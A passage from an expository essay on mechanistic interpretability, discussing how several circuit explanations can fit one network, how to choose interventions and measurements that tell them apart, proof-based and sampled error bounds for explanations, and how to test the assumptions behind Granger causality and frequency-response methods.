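A result can pass every control and still fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and an average of 536 ways per circuit to label the neurons as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables did. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

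A smaller network shows how this can happen. Let one neuron compute h₁ = ReLU(a + b), let another compute h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11,

h₁ = 0, 1, 1, 2
h₂ = 0, 0, 0, 1
output = 0, 1, 1, 0

We can describe h₁ as OR, h₂ as AND, and the output as "OR but not AND". We can also describe the network as part of an adder, where h₁ counts the ones, h₂ is the carry, and the output is the remaining digit.

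An experimenter can distinguish between the two descriptions by giving the network the input 01 and raising h₁ from 1 to 2. Under the first description, the output should stay the same, because OR is true either way. Under the second, the output should rise to 2 because the count has gone up, and it does. But if the experimenter records only whether the output is above one half, the result is the same before and after the change, so it doesn't rule out either description. The experimenter therefore has to choose the measurement as carefully as the intervention. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza only by measuring something that differs between the two methods.

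Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, up to about four gates. The researchers accept that large models may differ. XOR has only four possible inputs, which rule out very few explanations, while a language model handles an enormous variety of text. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

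They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions, and nobody needs to choose between them. Accepting more than one explanation is reasonable if the aim is to predict or control a network. It is harder to justify for someone claiming that a network contains an error corrector or a differential pair, since these claims are about which mechanism is present.

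*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit, and aims to guarantee stability. This would be useful, although a stable circuit can still be wrong.

### Proofs and error rates

Proofs offer another way to measure how much an explanation captures. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy exactly but requires no understanding of the network. An explanation is valuable if it leads to a shorter proof with nearly as good a guarantee. Yip and colleagues' error bound for modular addition is a small example. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

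A proof has to allow for the worst case in everything an explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 1,000 small contributions to a score, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.3 at most. Without proof that they are unrelated, the bound must allow for a total of 10. A loose bound may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that it leaves out many harmless details. Even when a bound is tight, a different explanation may give one just as tight.

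Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, studied a two-layer transformer that reads a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables and decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies it. They concluded that the first layer parses the clauses and the second tries different assignments, of which there are at most 32. To check this, they wrote the explanation as a program and compared it with the network step by step on samples, which gives only estimates of how well the two match. They measured how often each step matches by itself, how often the steps match when run in sequence, and how often the network's answer stays the same when the program replaces one or more of its steps.

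Testing the steps in sequence matters because errors can accumulate. If each of four steps is wrong for 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong for up to 4%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues tested the steps individually but not in sequence in their study of modular addition. Sampled error rates are much easier to obtain than proofs, but they apply only to inputs like those in the sample.

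### Testing a borrowed theorem's assumptions

Researchers can often directly check the assumptions behind methods from engineering and statistics. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which treats one signal as an influence on another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second's future. Some results were right, such as the influence of the chip's registers on its accumulator, the register that holds results. But in Pitfall the method missed the influence in the opposite direction, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

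Inferring influence from prediction assumes that no unmeasured signal drives both regions. If one instruction changes region A immediately and region B a moment later, A's past predicts B perfectly, even though disconnecting A would leave B unaffected. In a simulated chip or a neural network, an experimenter can test for influence by disconnecting A and checking whether B changes.

The assumptions behind a frequency response are just as easy to test. The Tracr head that computes the fraction of "x" tokens gives equal scores to all tokens so far, and like any such head, it is not time-invariant. Someone who had never seen the program could discover this by adding one token to the front of a text and checking whether the output changes in any way beyond shifting one step later.
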